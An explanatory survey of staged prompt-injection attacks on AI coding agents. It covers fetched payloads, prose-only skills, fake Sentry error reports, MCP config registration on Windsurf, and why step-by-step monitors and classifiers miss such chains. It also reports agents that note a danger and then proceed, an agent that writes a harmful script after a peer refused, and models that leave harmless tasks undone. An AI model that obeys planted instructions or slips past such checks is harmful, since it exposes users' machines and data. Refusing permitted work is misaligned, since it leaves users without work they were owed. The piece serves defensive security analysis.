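# Staged attacks in which an AI agent is led to build the exploit itself

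## What agents are and what a staged attack on one looks like

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web or call other services. In a staged attack, the attacker writes text that contains no harmful code but leads the agent through several steps that each look ordinary. The agent's own actions supply the payload, which is the part that does the damage. The agent may download the payload, write it, or store something that takes effect later. The person who gave the agent its task does not want any of this and may not see it happen. Many defences scan text or code for harmful content before an agent uses it, but in a staged attack there may be none to find at that point.

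### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces more text, and a harness, the software that turns the model's text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness places the user's request in a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug may therefore have written only a few lines of the prompt. The rest comes from files, command output,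 web pages and error messages.

The harness also loads instructions and tools that shape how the agent works. An instruction file contains standing instructions for a user or project, such as how to run the tests. Codex gathers these instructions from several sources and places them before the user's message, under the same role label as that message. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, but leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

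A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of job. People share skills on public marketplaces much as programmers share code libraries. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness puts a skill's text straight into the model's working context, where it functions as an order, whereas a library's documentation is passive. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control content for stored text that the harness treats as instructions, which covers skill texts, policy files and the agent's saved memory. Registration means adding a tool, server, skill or standing instruction that the harness will later trust. Agents can often do this themselves, since much of this material is ordinary files.

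### Orders and material in one stream

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of labeled text. In Codex, each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and the results of tool calls are marked as results. That mark shows how the text arrived but not who wrote it, so a project's README file gets the same mark whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

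Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, finds that tool output typically re-enters the agent's context with no explicit sign of how far to trust it. Chu ranks the sources an agent may read by how much trust they should get, from the developer through the operator and the user down to the environment, which is everything the agent reads from the outside world. Most implementations implicitly give the environment high trust although it ranks last, a fault Chu calls principal trust inversion.

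Better labels would only partly solve the problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. A database separates commands from data, and a programmer can force it to treat an input purely as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over text in the data that resembles them, or mark which passages are data. David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

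The telephone network once had a similar weakness because it carried control commands and callers' voices on the same channel. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel (Schneier on Security, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). Current language models have no separate channel for commands.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The description fits agents well because an agent on a developer's laptop may have the developer's access to files, passwords and the network, while the attacker may only be able to write a web page that the agent will read.

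### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection began as something users did to chatbots. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates this form to September 2022 and calls it direct injection, because the attacker types the instructions directly into the chatbot. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that someone else's model will retrieve. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, which the recruiter's screening software treats as an instruction to approve the candidate.

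Greshake and colleagues worked with Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Those systems are long out of date, but the paper anticipated most of what followed. They described small injections that make the model fetch a larger one from another source, and injections that persist between sessions through the model's memory. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details.

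Agents with tools for running commands can do much more damage on a user's own machine than those systems mostly could. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three open-source frameworks in which several agents share a task. They found that a malicious web page led the systems to run harmful code 45 to 64 percent of the time, averaged across models. In one experiment, the agent responsible for writing code refused to produce anything malicious. A second agent, whose job was to read files, then wrote a harmful script along with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

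### Three forms of staged attack

Published staged attacks differ in how the agent gets the payload. In the simplest form, the agent fetches it. The text the agent reads, such as a software project's setup notes, is harmless in itself, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. The payload arrives from somewhere else while the agent works. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind, in which the project's own files never contained the payload.

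An agent can also write or assemble the payload itself from plain-language instructions. Liu and colleagues showed that a skill containing only prose could lead coding agents to write and run harmful code. Similarly, a set of house rules could lead a new caretaker to cut a spare key and leave it outside, although no key came with the rules.

In the third form, registration, the agent saves something that the harness will later treat as trusted. Tan and colleagues give a mild example. A project note contains an instruction to include a short diagnostic section in every release report. Later, a settings file defines that section as text taken from a private notes file. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies private text into a shared document. Neither file obviously contains an attack, and a check that examines one step at a time can pass both.

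Studies also differ in the access they assume the attacker starts with. Liu and colleagues assume that the victim has already installed the attacker's skill, and study what happens next. Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only outside content that the agent reads, and not the user's request, the system prompt or the skills already registered. This attacker therefore has to get the agent to install the skill.

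Registration also differs from the other forms in timing. Fetching or writing a payload can do harm in the same session in which the agent reads the text. Something the agent has registered can wait for a later session, when the original web page or document is no longer in the conversation. *ZoneClaw* (2026), a paper on defending agent memory, isolates this effect in experiments with OpenClaw, a widely used open-source harness. The agent encounters the attacker's content in a first session, which is triggered by a user's request in one variant and by the agent's own scheduled activity in another. The researchers then keep only the saved workspace files and start a fresh copy of the agent with no record of the earlier conversation. If the attack affects this second session, it must have carried over through the files.

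Attackers can combine these forms. Brodt and colleagues describe an October 2024 demonstration in which instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory (registration) made it return repeatedly to an outside page for new instructions (fetching).

### Single commands and malicious users

An ordinary injection puts the whole harmful order in one place, such as an email that directs an assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. Newer models have become good at spotting these. Tan and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of trials (in some studies, of steps) in which the attacker succeeds. For GPT-5.4, then a recent OpenAI model, with no defence, the rate was zero on their selection from AgentDojo, an established set of injection tests, and in a brief run on a second set, InjecAgent. It was 95.5 percent on ClawTrojan, the researchers' own collection of multi-step attacks.

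The number of steps may not explain all of that contrast, because the tests also differ in their tasks and goals, and the team that reports the high figure designed the attacks behind it. A stricter experiment would keep the attacker's goal fixed and vary only whether the attack came in one piece or several. Still, a model that scores zero on the older tests has not shown that it can resist injection in general.

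Defences must also be judged by their false positive rate, the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag or block. A defence that blocked everything would cut the attack success rate to zero but make the agent useless. ClawTrojan contains 339 attacks and only 23 harmless or borderline cases, so each false alarm raises the rate by more than four percentage points.

People also confuse staged attacks with a trick that malicious users play on chatbots, in which they break a forbidden request into small, innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. Security researchers class this as jailbreaking, which means bypassing a model's safety training. The user is the attacker in that case, whereas in a staged attack the user is what Triedman and colleagues call "an unwitting victim". This matters to defenders because they can check everything the agent does against a victim's honest request,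 but not against a malicious user's requests, which are part of the deception.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues, among them the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, place these attacks in a wider family. They use the word promptware for prompts that behave like malware, and they adapt the kill chain, a stage-by-stage model of computer intrusions associated with the defence company Lockheed Martin. Their version has seven stages:

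1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do what its training or its system prompt forbids.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt makes the model take stock of the files, tools and other agents within reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions lodge in the application's memory, or in documents that it will retrieve again.
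5. Command and control: the compromised application keeps collecting fresh instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the result, such as stolen data, a payment or code running on the victim's machine.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. The researchers offer the scheme as an aid to thinking and do not claim that it covers every attack.

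They applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The paper calls these cases "prominent" and "documented" but gives no search method or rule for including them. Its main count, the number of attacks that cross four or more stages, is also inconsistent: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the case-by-case table. In the table, 13 attacks cross four stages, nine cross five, and none crosses more. The figure of 15 matches the table's count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

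Brodt and colleagues see a steady progression over time. No attack from 2023 reached four stages, while seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that did. But only three cases are from 2023, and the later change, from 58 to 71 percent, is small for a hand-picked sample that mixes laboratory demonstrations with real incidents. The table is good evidence that long attacks on working products are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

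A high stage count also doesn't make an attack staged in the sense used here. The kill chain's stages describe what an attack achieves, so an attack can cross five of them with its entire payload written out in the first email, while a staged attack may cross only two. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access alone may be enough when the injected instructions ask for things the model would do anyway. The designer of a staged attack tries to use only such requests. If the designer succeeds, the attack needs no jailbreak, and a defence that watches for jailbreaks won't detect it.

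## Why checking each step separately can miss the whole

A content filter judges one web page, file or piece of code at a time, and a permission prompt lets the user approve or reject a single command. Staged attacks exploit the assumption behind both checks that a run made up of acceptable steps is itself acceptable.

### The argument in symbols

Tan and colleagues write an agent's run as a sequence of contexts and actions:

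τ = (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₙ, aₙ)

A filter usually examines only what is new, so let xₜ be the text that reaches the agent at step t, and aₜ the action the agent takes next. The filter gives each item a score s and blocks the item if the score reaches a threshold θ. Harm, H, is a property of the whole run, with H(τ) = 1 if the run is harmful. A staged attack gets past the filter when

s(xₜ) < θ and s(aₜ) < θ for every t, but H(τ) = 1.

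The filter scores each item separately, so lowering its threshold θ can stop a staged attack only by blocking an item that is harmless on its own.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 computer tasks built around the same condition. In one, a colleague asks an assistant to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The booking is harmful, although neither page is harmful on its own. The researchers gave a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek either single pages or the full set, and asked whether it was safe to proceed. With the full set, the model separated harmful tasks from harmless twins well, with a discrimination score of 0.88 to 0.92. With only the page about the person or only the page about the session, the average score was 0.00. The harm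 in these tasks is accidental, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could build such a chain. It does show that a checker can perform well when it sees all the pages but no better than chance when it sees only one.

The same problem arises when a defender approves components one by one. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if that capability requires several others at once. For example, an agent that can read private files and another that can send messages to strangers could together leak those files.

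Checking an agent step by step can still work if the checker remembers earlier steps. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies a gate that allows or blocks each action before it happens. The result covers policies whose violations have a "bad prefix", a point in the run by which the rule is broken whatever happens next. Ray proves that a gate can enforce such a policy exactly when its memory can represent what the policy needs to track. For example, enforcing a daily limit on payments to one recipient requires a running total. Without it, a filter will pass every payment that is individually under the limit, even if together they exceed it. The proof assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether a message contains personal data, but real classifiers sometimes get these wrong.

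Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested the value of memory on a live agent. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent made disclosures that were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered the disclosures in combination eliminated the failures.

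### Why agents meet the condition

Three features of agents make it practical to build a harmful run from harmless-looking parts.

A skill can describe an action in prose and leave the model to write the code, so a malware scanner has no code to examine in the skill. The prose may also fit an innocent purpose. For example, a request to copy configuration files to a server could be a backup or a theft, depending on who owns the server.

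The agent also acts with the user's permissions, so an access control system will often let it read a file or make a payment. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes a banking agent that checks a balance, lists the saved payees, adds a new one and transfers money. A customer might ask for any of these steps. The harm depends on who the new payee is and whether the customer wanted to pay them. The paper cites STAC, a study of such chains, in which attacks on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

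Finally, text that the agent saves can return later as an instruction. In the notation above, action a₂ might copy a sentence from a document into a settings file, and the sentence then reappears in x₉ as a standing instruction. A filter that judged the sentence as information would not have checked whether it was safe as an instruction. Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. Narayan and colleagues point out that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, and that the protocol has no built-in way for the agent's side to detect the change.

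### The last intervention point

A defence must act no later than what Tan and colleagues call the last intervention point, the step after which no one can prevent the attack. Where that point falls depends on what the attacker wants. Nobody can recall private data once it has left the machine, so the last chance to protect it comes just before the agent sends it. A registration attack may leave much more time, because deleting the saved instruction at any point before something triggers it prevents the harm. But if the defence blocks only one harmful action, the instruction survives and can lead to another attempt in a later session. Tan and colleagues therefore want a defence both to block the attack in time and to keep unsafe text out of the saved workspace.

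An alarm can also come too early. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) give the example of an agent that drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have no evidence behind it, and one at message 71 would come after the attacker had the data. They count an alarm as timely only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In their prompt injection cases, the median window was two messages long.

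*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks both the first step at which a risk is visible and the last step at which intervention still helps. These can be the same step, and an attacker who hides the purpose of a staged attack until the end is trying to make them so. The defender then has only one step at which to recognize the risk and intervene in time.

### How small error rates add up

A weak filter gets several chances at a staged attack, which might seem to make up for its weakness. Suppose that it flags each step of a five-step attack with probability 5 percent, and that the flags are independent, meaning that a flag on one step makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one flag is

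1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The filter catches 23 percent of such attacks and misses the other 77 percent. Harmless sessions also give it many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless steps, again independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-step session is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So 87 percent of harmless sessions contain at least one false alarm, and the average session contains two. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. To catch 90 percent of the five-step attacks, the filter would need a 37 percent chance of flagging each attack step. To keep false alarms to one harmless session in ten, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 1,900.

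Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a check of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its actions in place of the user. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent, measured on a small set of 52 real cases.

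Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per check, 200 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in 55 percent of sessions. The observed rate of blocks can be much lower. About 10 percent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and some of those blocks were presumably correct. One reason is that file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, so a session of 200 steps may contain far fewer than 200 checks. Anthropic also makes each mistake less disruptive. A blocked agent normally looks for another way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

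Alarms that go to a person take up attention as well as time. Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so prompting people more often may lead to worse decisions.

Other monitors show the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Gu and colleagues found that the two monitors that missed the fewest attacks also flagged 58.7 and 65.3 percent of safe runs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and dataset. In each combination, between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of the alarms were false. True and false alarms had scores too similar for any threshold to separate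 them cleanly. False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in everyday use, where attacks are presumably much rarer than in these datasets.

### When flags are correlated or signals are absent

Real flags are rarely independent. If the same feature, such as an unfamiliar web address, determines the score of all five attack steps, the filter flags all of them or none. Five checks then catch no more attacks than one, and the catch rate falls from 23 percent back to 5. If no attack received more than one flag, the rate would be 25 percent. Correlation also affects how many sessions have false alarms, often in the defender's favour. An average of two false alarms per session could come from a tenth of sessions having 20 each and the other 90 percent having none.

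The example assumed that the filter flags attack steps five times as often as harmless ones. The problem is worse if attack steps look exactly like ordinary work, because the filter then flags both at the same rate. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, it would catch about 5 percent of five-step attacks, all by chance. To catch 23 percent, it would have to flag 5 percent of harmless steps, and nearly every 200-step session would then contain a false alarm.

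A defender can control false alarms over a whole session without assuming that the scores at each step are independent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that predict whether an agent will complete a task correctly. The method records the most suspicious score in each of a set of successful runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceed it. This can miss many failures. On one question-answering dataset, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40 percent, it flagged only 36 percent of failing runs. When the researchers applied it to evidence accumulated across steps, detection rose to 78 percent, with false alarms still below the limit. However, these were ordinary failures, and an attacker could try to keep the accumulated evidence low too.

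Ray explains why better use of context can improve detection in ways that changing a threshold cannot. For each rate of missed violations, the available information sets a lowest possible false alarm rate. No combination of filters using the same information can go below that limit, but additional information can lower it.

### The final action is still observable

An attacker can keep the payload out of everything the agent reads, but the attack must eventually run code, or write or send data, to do harm. When the agent takes that step through a tool call, the harness has to execute the call, so a check in the harness has a chance to block it. The check needs to cover every program launch, because a running program can act without further tool calls.

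Pramod and colleagues' results suggest that such checks can work even with little context. They compared a monitor that received only the agent's current message with one that received the whole history and judged the agent's current action. Each was allowed to flag at most 10 percent of harmless runs. On prompt injection, the single-message monitor caught 81.5 percent of attacks and the full-history monitor caught 99.7 percent. On harmful tasks that a malicious user had split into innocent-looking requests, they caught 78.4 and 94.3 percent. A carefully staged attack could be harder to catch, because a language model wrote the test runs and the injections came from AgentDojo, whose attacks newer models resist well.

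Anthropic designed its classifier to judge what an action will do when it runs. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. If the script assembles a command from pieces, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the assembled command. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

Recognising the harm can still depend on facts outside the command. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from the classifier so that injected text cannot reach it and the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. As a result, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or invented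 it. Adding the withheld text made the classifier perform worse in tests. This is compatible with Ray's theorem because the theorem concerns the best possible use of information.

Some violations can't be detected even from a complete record of one run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If a confidential interview changes which free slots the assistant offers, the offers leak information about the interview, even though each one looks normal. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs with and without the interview. Such a comparison usually isn't needed to catch an agent running unwanted code or sending out a private file, because those actions break a rule within a single run.

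An agent may also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3 percent of the runs that led them to it. The researchers examined the records of some reasoning models and found that in 50 to 87 percent of the harmful runs, the model had stated the conflict before confirming the booking or order. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed the harmful action far less often, in at most 3.6 percent of runs, but three of the five configurations also left between a third and three quarters of the harmless tasks unfinished.

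## Published demonstrations against coding agents

In 2026, security researchers demonstrated successful staged attacks against coding agents in everyday use, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Windsurf. Some attacks led the agent to fetch the payload during a routine task. One got the agent to register a new MCP server, which the editor then started without prompting the user.

### A setup task with the payload held elsewhere

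Hall and Engelbrecht published their attack on Claude Code on 25 June 2026 through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. They wanted to know whether someone who controlled only a public code repository could take over the machine of anyone who opened it with Claude Code, without putting any malicious code in the repository. In the demonstration, a developer gives Claude Code a link to a project and asks it to get the project running. The attack then has five stages:

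1. Claude Code reads the project's setup notes and installs the packages they list.
2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error because nobody has initialised it. The error message names the command that will fix this.
3. Claude Code runs that command, which the setup notes also recommend.
4. The command starts a setup script. The script looks up a value in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and runs that value as a command.
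5. The value is the payload. It connects the developer's machine to the attacker's server, and the attacker can then type commands with the developer's permissions.

Many programs won't run until they are set up, and a developer who delegates setup to an agent wants it to handle errors like this one. The developer sees only two lines of output, one when setup starts and one when it finishes. Meanwhile, the attacker can read passwords and access keys and install something to maintain access. The attacker can also replace the payload at any time by editing the DNS record, without changing the repository.

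Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository "contained no malicious code", that no scanner would ever catch the attack and that no human reviewer would ever see it. That is true of the payload but not of the script that fetched it, which was in the repository and ran whatever text came back from a record the attacker controlled. They print the script and call the line that runs this text "the whole trick". Programs normally treat configuration values, such as a region name or port number, as data. A careful reviewer could have asked why this script executed one, even without knowing what the value was. A scanner could also flag code that retrieves text and runs it, although this would cause false alarms because some legitimate installers work the same way.

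The repository held a loader, meaning code that fetches a payload and runs it. A person or tool that opened the script before the agent acted could therefore have found it. The command that Claude Code ran gave no sign of the DNS lookup. Hall and Engelbrecht describe the payload as three steps removed from anything the agent evaluated, but they don't report whether Claude Code read the script before running it. It may have read the script and gone ahead with the same evidence a human reviewer would have had. If it didn't read the script, a rule that agents must read scripts from strangers before running them might have helped.

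A person who followed the same setup notes by hand would have run the same script, so the attack doesn't depend on a weakness that only language models have. The agent read the notes and ran the script without the developer looking at either. Hall and Engelbrecht didn't compare the agent with people doing the same job, so it's unclear whether this makes victims more likely. They also don't report the number of attempts, the model version or the permission settings. Those settings determine whether the developer would have had to approve the initialisation command, though an approval prompt would have shown only a command that looked ordinary.

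Neither Hall and Engelbrecht nor SecurityWeek's news report on the case, *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, mentions a reply from Anthropic or a fix. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts fetch. An agent could already show the scripts by opening the files, but showing what they fetch is harder because that text isn't on the machine until the script requests it.

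### A payload inside the repository

An attacker may also be able to keep the payload inside the project itself. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which researchers added a harmful program to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographical locations. They also added documentation recommending a security-checking script, which launched the program. When asked to perform security testing on the library, Claude Code and Codex each ran the program.

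The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode with three Anthropic models, and Codex in a similar mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents examined the program before running it and judged it safe, because the researchers had disguised it as a checking tool. When the researchers asked two of the models directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any.

The documentation in the AI Now case recommended a tool that suited the user's task, but gave no overt order to run the harmful program. The 0DIN error message similarly recommended the next step in a setup. In both cases a user could reasonably have wanted the agent to follow the advice. The AI Now case also shows that an agent can fail to recognise a payload it has access to. But a conventional malware scanner could have examined the payload file in that case, while in the 0DIN case it would have had only the loader.

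### Agentjacking: instructions in an error report

Both attacks require the victim to open a project that the attacker has written or altered. Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, showed that an attacker can instead send text to a service the victim's team already uses. The company calls this technique agentjacking in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), first published on 9 June.

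Tenet demonstrated an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and applications. A website sends these reports using a key that anyone can see in the page's code. Sentry made the key public by design because it only allows sending reports, but this lets strangers send them too. Tenet sent a false report that included instructions for resolving the error, formatted to look like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent retrieves the reports through Sentry's MCP server, follows the false instructions, and downloads and runs a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Tenet made the package used in these tests for that purpose, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. A criminal's package could have stolen access keys or the contents of private repositories.

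The injected text here was more direct than in the 0DIN attack because it told the agent which package to run, but the payload was still elsewhere.

Press reports agree on a success rate of 85 percent but differ on what it measures. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes it to controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, mentions it together with tests on more than 100 real-world targets. Only Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, says that it applies to Claude Code alone and that the 100 or more agents came from separate rounds of testing. None of the three gives the number of attempts. If there were 17 successes in 20 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval would be 62 to 97 percent; with 85 in 100, it would be 76 to 91 percent.

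Similarly, the figure of 100 can't be used to calculate a success rate. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as the number of company environments in which Tenet tested the attack, while Hackread describes it as the number of organisations whose agents ran the test package. A rate requires both the number of tests and the number of successes, and this figure is only one of them.

Tenet ran the attack on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, and continued until 17 June, the date of SiliconANGLE's report on the company's launch. The agents ran the package even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The press accounts don't include what the agents were allowed to run without approval, which could greatly affect the success rate. Hackread and Muncaster also don't mention whether the organisations had agreed to take part. If they hadn't, the tests were closer to real conditions than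 most laboratory work, because ordinary developers were using the agents with their own settings.

Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would let a stranger send in a false report. An organisation is at risk only if someone there has connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to work on the reports, and the count doesn't measure either condition. Callahan adds that only 71 of the organisations had sites ranked in the top million on the web.

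Tenet says firewalls and other security tools missed the attack because every action in it was authorised. But the developer had asked for a bug fix and had never agreed to run a stranger's package. A monitor could have treated that mismatch as evidence of an attack, though only weak evidence, since fixing a bug often involves installing something.

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one piece of text from Tenet's demonstration, which stops little beyond copies of that demonstration. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, Sentry also advised customers that only middleware, software placed between its service and the agent, could defend against the attack.

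Sentry has a point, because a service that accepts error messages from the public can't know which ones are genuine. But Sentry controls how its MCP server presents them, and it could make outside text look different from its own guidance. That might not be enough, since warnings about untrusted data failed in Tenet's tests. Tenet's remedy, a free set of configuration files for Cursor and Claude Code, includes such a warning. Callahan reports that it also makes the agent get a person's approval before running commands that come from outside tools, and this approval step is probably more important than the warning.

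A follow-up in August 2026 added another agent to the chain. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet sent Sentry a false report, and Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, turned it into a proposed fix. Seer passed the fix to a coding agent, which ran the attacker's code. The coding agent received the instruction as a recommendation from Seer, with no apparent sign that it came from a stranger's report. A defence based on which tool delivered the text would therefore have accepted it. Tenet also found a separate flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application that could send data to an outside server, and Anthropic fixed that one.

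### Registering a new MCP server

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published flaws in the way software starts MCP servers. One allows a registration attack on Windsurf, an AI code editor.

An MCP server can run on a remote machine or on the user's own. For each local server, the configuration file contains the command that starts it. The client (the part of the editor that talks to MCP servers) runs this command and exchanges messages with the resulting program through standard input and output (STDIO). OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that Anthropic's standard MCP software runs whatever command the configuration file gives for a local server. If the command doesn't start a real MCP server, the client gets an error message, but only after the command has run.

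If an agent can write to the MCP configuration file and the client starts new entries as soon as they appear, the agent can run any program as the user by editing that file. The harness might have refused the same command, or asked the user about it, if the agent had requested it directly. But the client runs configuration entries as part of its normal startup work, outside the checks on the agent's tool calls. Like anything else an agent registers, the entry also carries over to later sessions.

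The attack on Windsurf begins when a user visits the attacker's website, copies a prompt that looks legitimate and gives it to the editor. Windsurf then requests content from the site and receives instructions that the user hasn't seen. It edits its own MCP configuration without showing the user what will change, and the new entry's command runs immediately. *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms that Windsurf version 1.9544.26 can register a malicious server automatically and run commands "without further user interaction".

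OX Security calls this a "zero-click" attack, which is a little strong because the user has to copy the prompt first. However, the user never gets a chance to approve the registration or the command. OX Security rates the flaw critical, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists a score of 8.0 out of 10, which counts as high.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, although each asks the user at least once before changing the MCP configuration. The makers of all four rejected the reports as expected behaviour because the user had explicitly allowed the change. OX Security objects that a user can give this permission without knowing what the new entry contains or does. Displaying the full command lets the user make an informed decision, but a prompt that only asks whether to edit a settings file doesn't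 show that a program is about to start.

The larger dispute was with Anthropic, which created MCP. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security repeatedly recommended changes to the shared software. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and holding developers responsible for checking what reaches the software. A launcher for local programs has to run commands, so the danger depends largely on who can write the entry and whether the client asks for approval before acting on it. OX Security replies that one change to the shared software would protect every product built on it, whereas separate fixes will leave gaps.

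In its own tests, OX Security bypassed a partial fix in Flowise, a tool for building agents. Flowise's makers had restricted MCP entries to a short list of approved programs, but one of those programs could start others. A list of complete commands, fixed in advance by the developer, would be harder to bypass, and OX Security proposed this to Anthropic as one option.

OX Security's status table lists the Windsurf flaw as reported rather than patched, and the NVD entry names no corrected version. The table does list patches for LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. Cursor's developers fixed a different flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-31854 Detail*. In versions before 2.0, instructions on a web page, combined with a way around Cursor's list of permitted commands, could lead the agent to run commands the user hadn't intended.

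Only one of the four groups of flaws in the OX Security disclosures involves misleading an agent. In that group, which includes Windsurf, the agent reads planted text and then changes its own configuration. In the other three, the attacker enters a command directly through a web page or a network request. The headline figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations are therefore a poor measure of exposure to staged attacks.

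ARMO, another security vendor, accepts the research as real but objects to the emphasis on MCP. MCP is only one of many configuration mechanisms on a developer's machine that can start programs, so a defender who protected only the MCP file would leave the others open. AI Now offers some support for ARMO's view, noting that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks that used configuration files to reach Claude Code.

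### From a working attack to a measure of risk

One successful run shows that a product can be attacked in a certain way, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the attack works, because a researcher can keep revising an attack and publish only the version that succeeds. A success rate measured on that version applies only to the finished attack against one model with one set of permissions.

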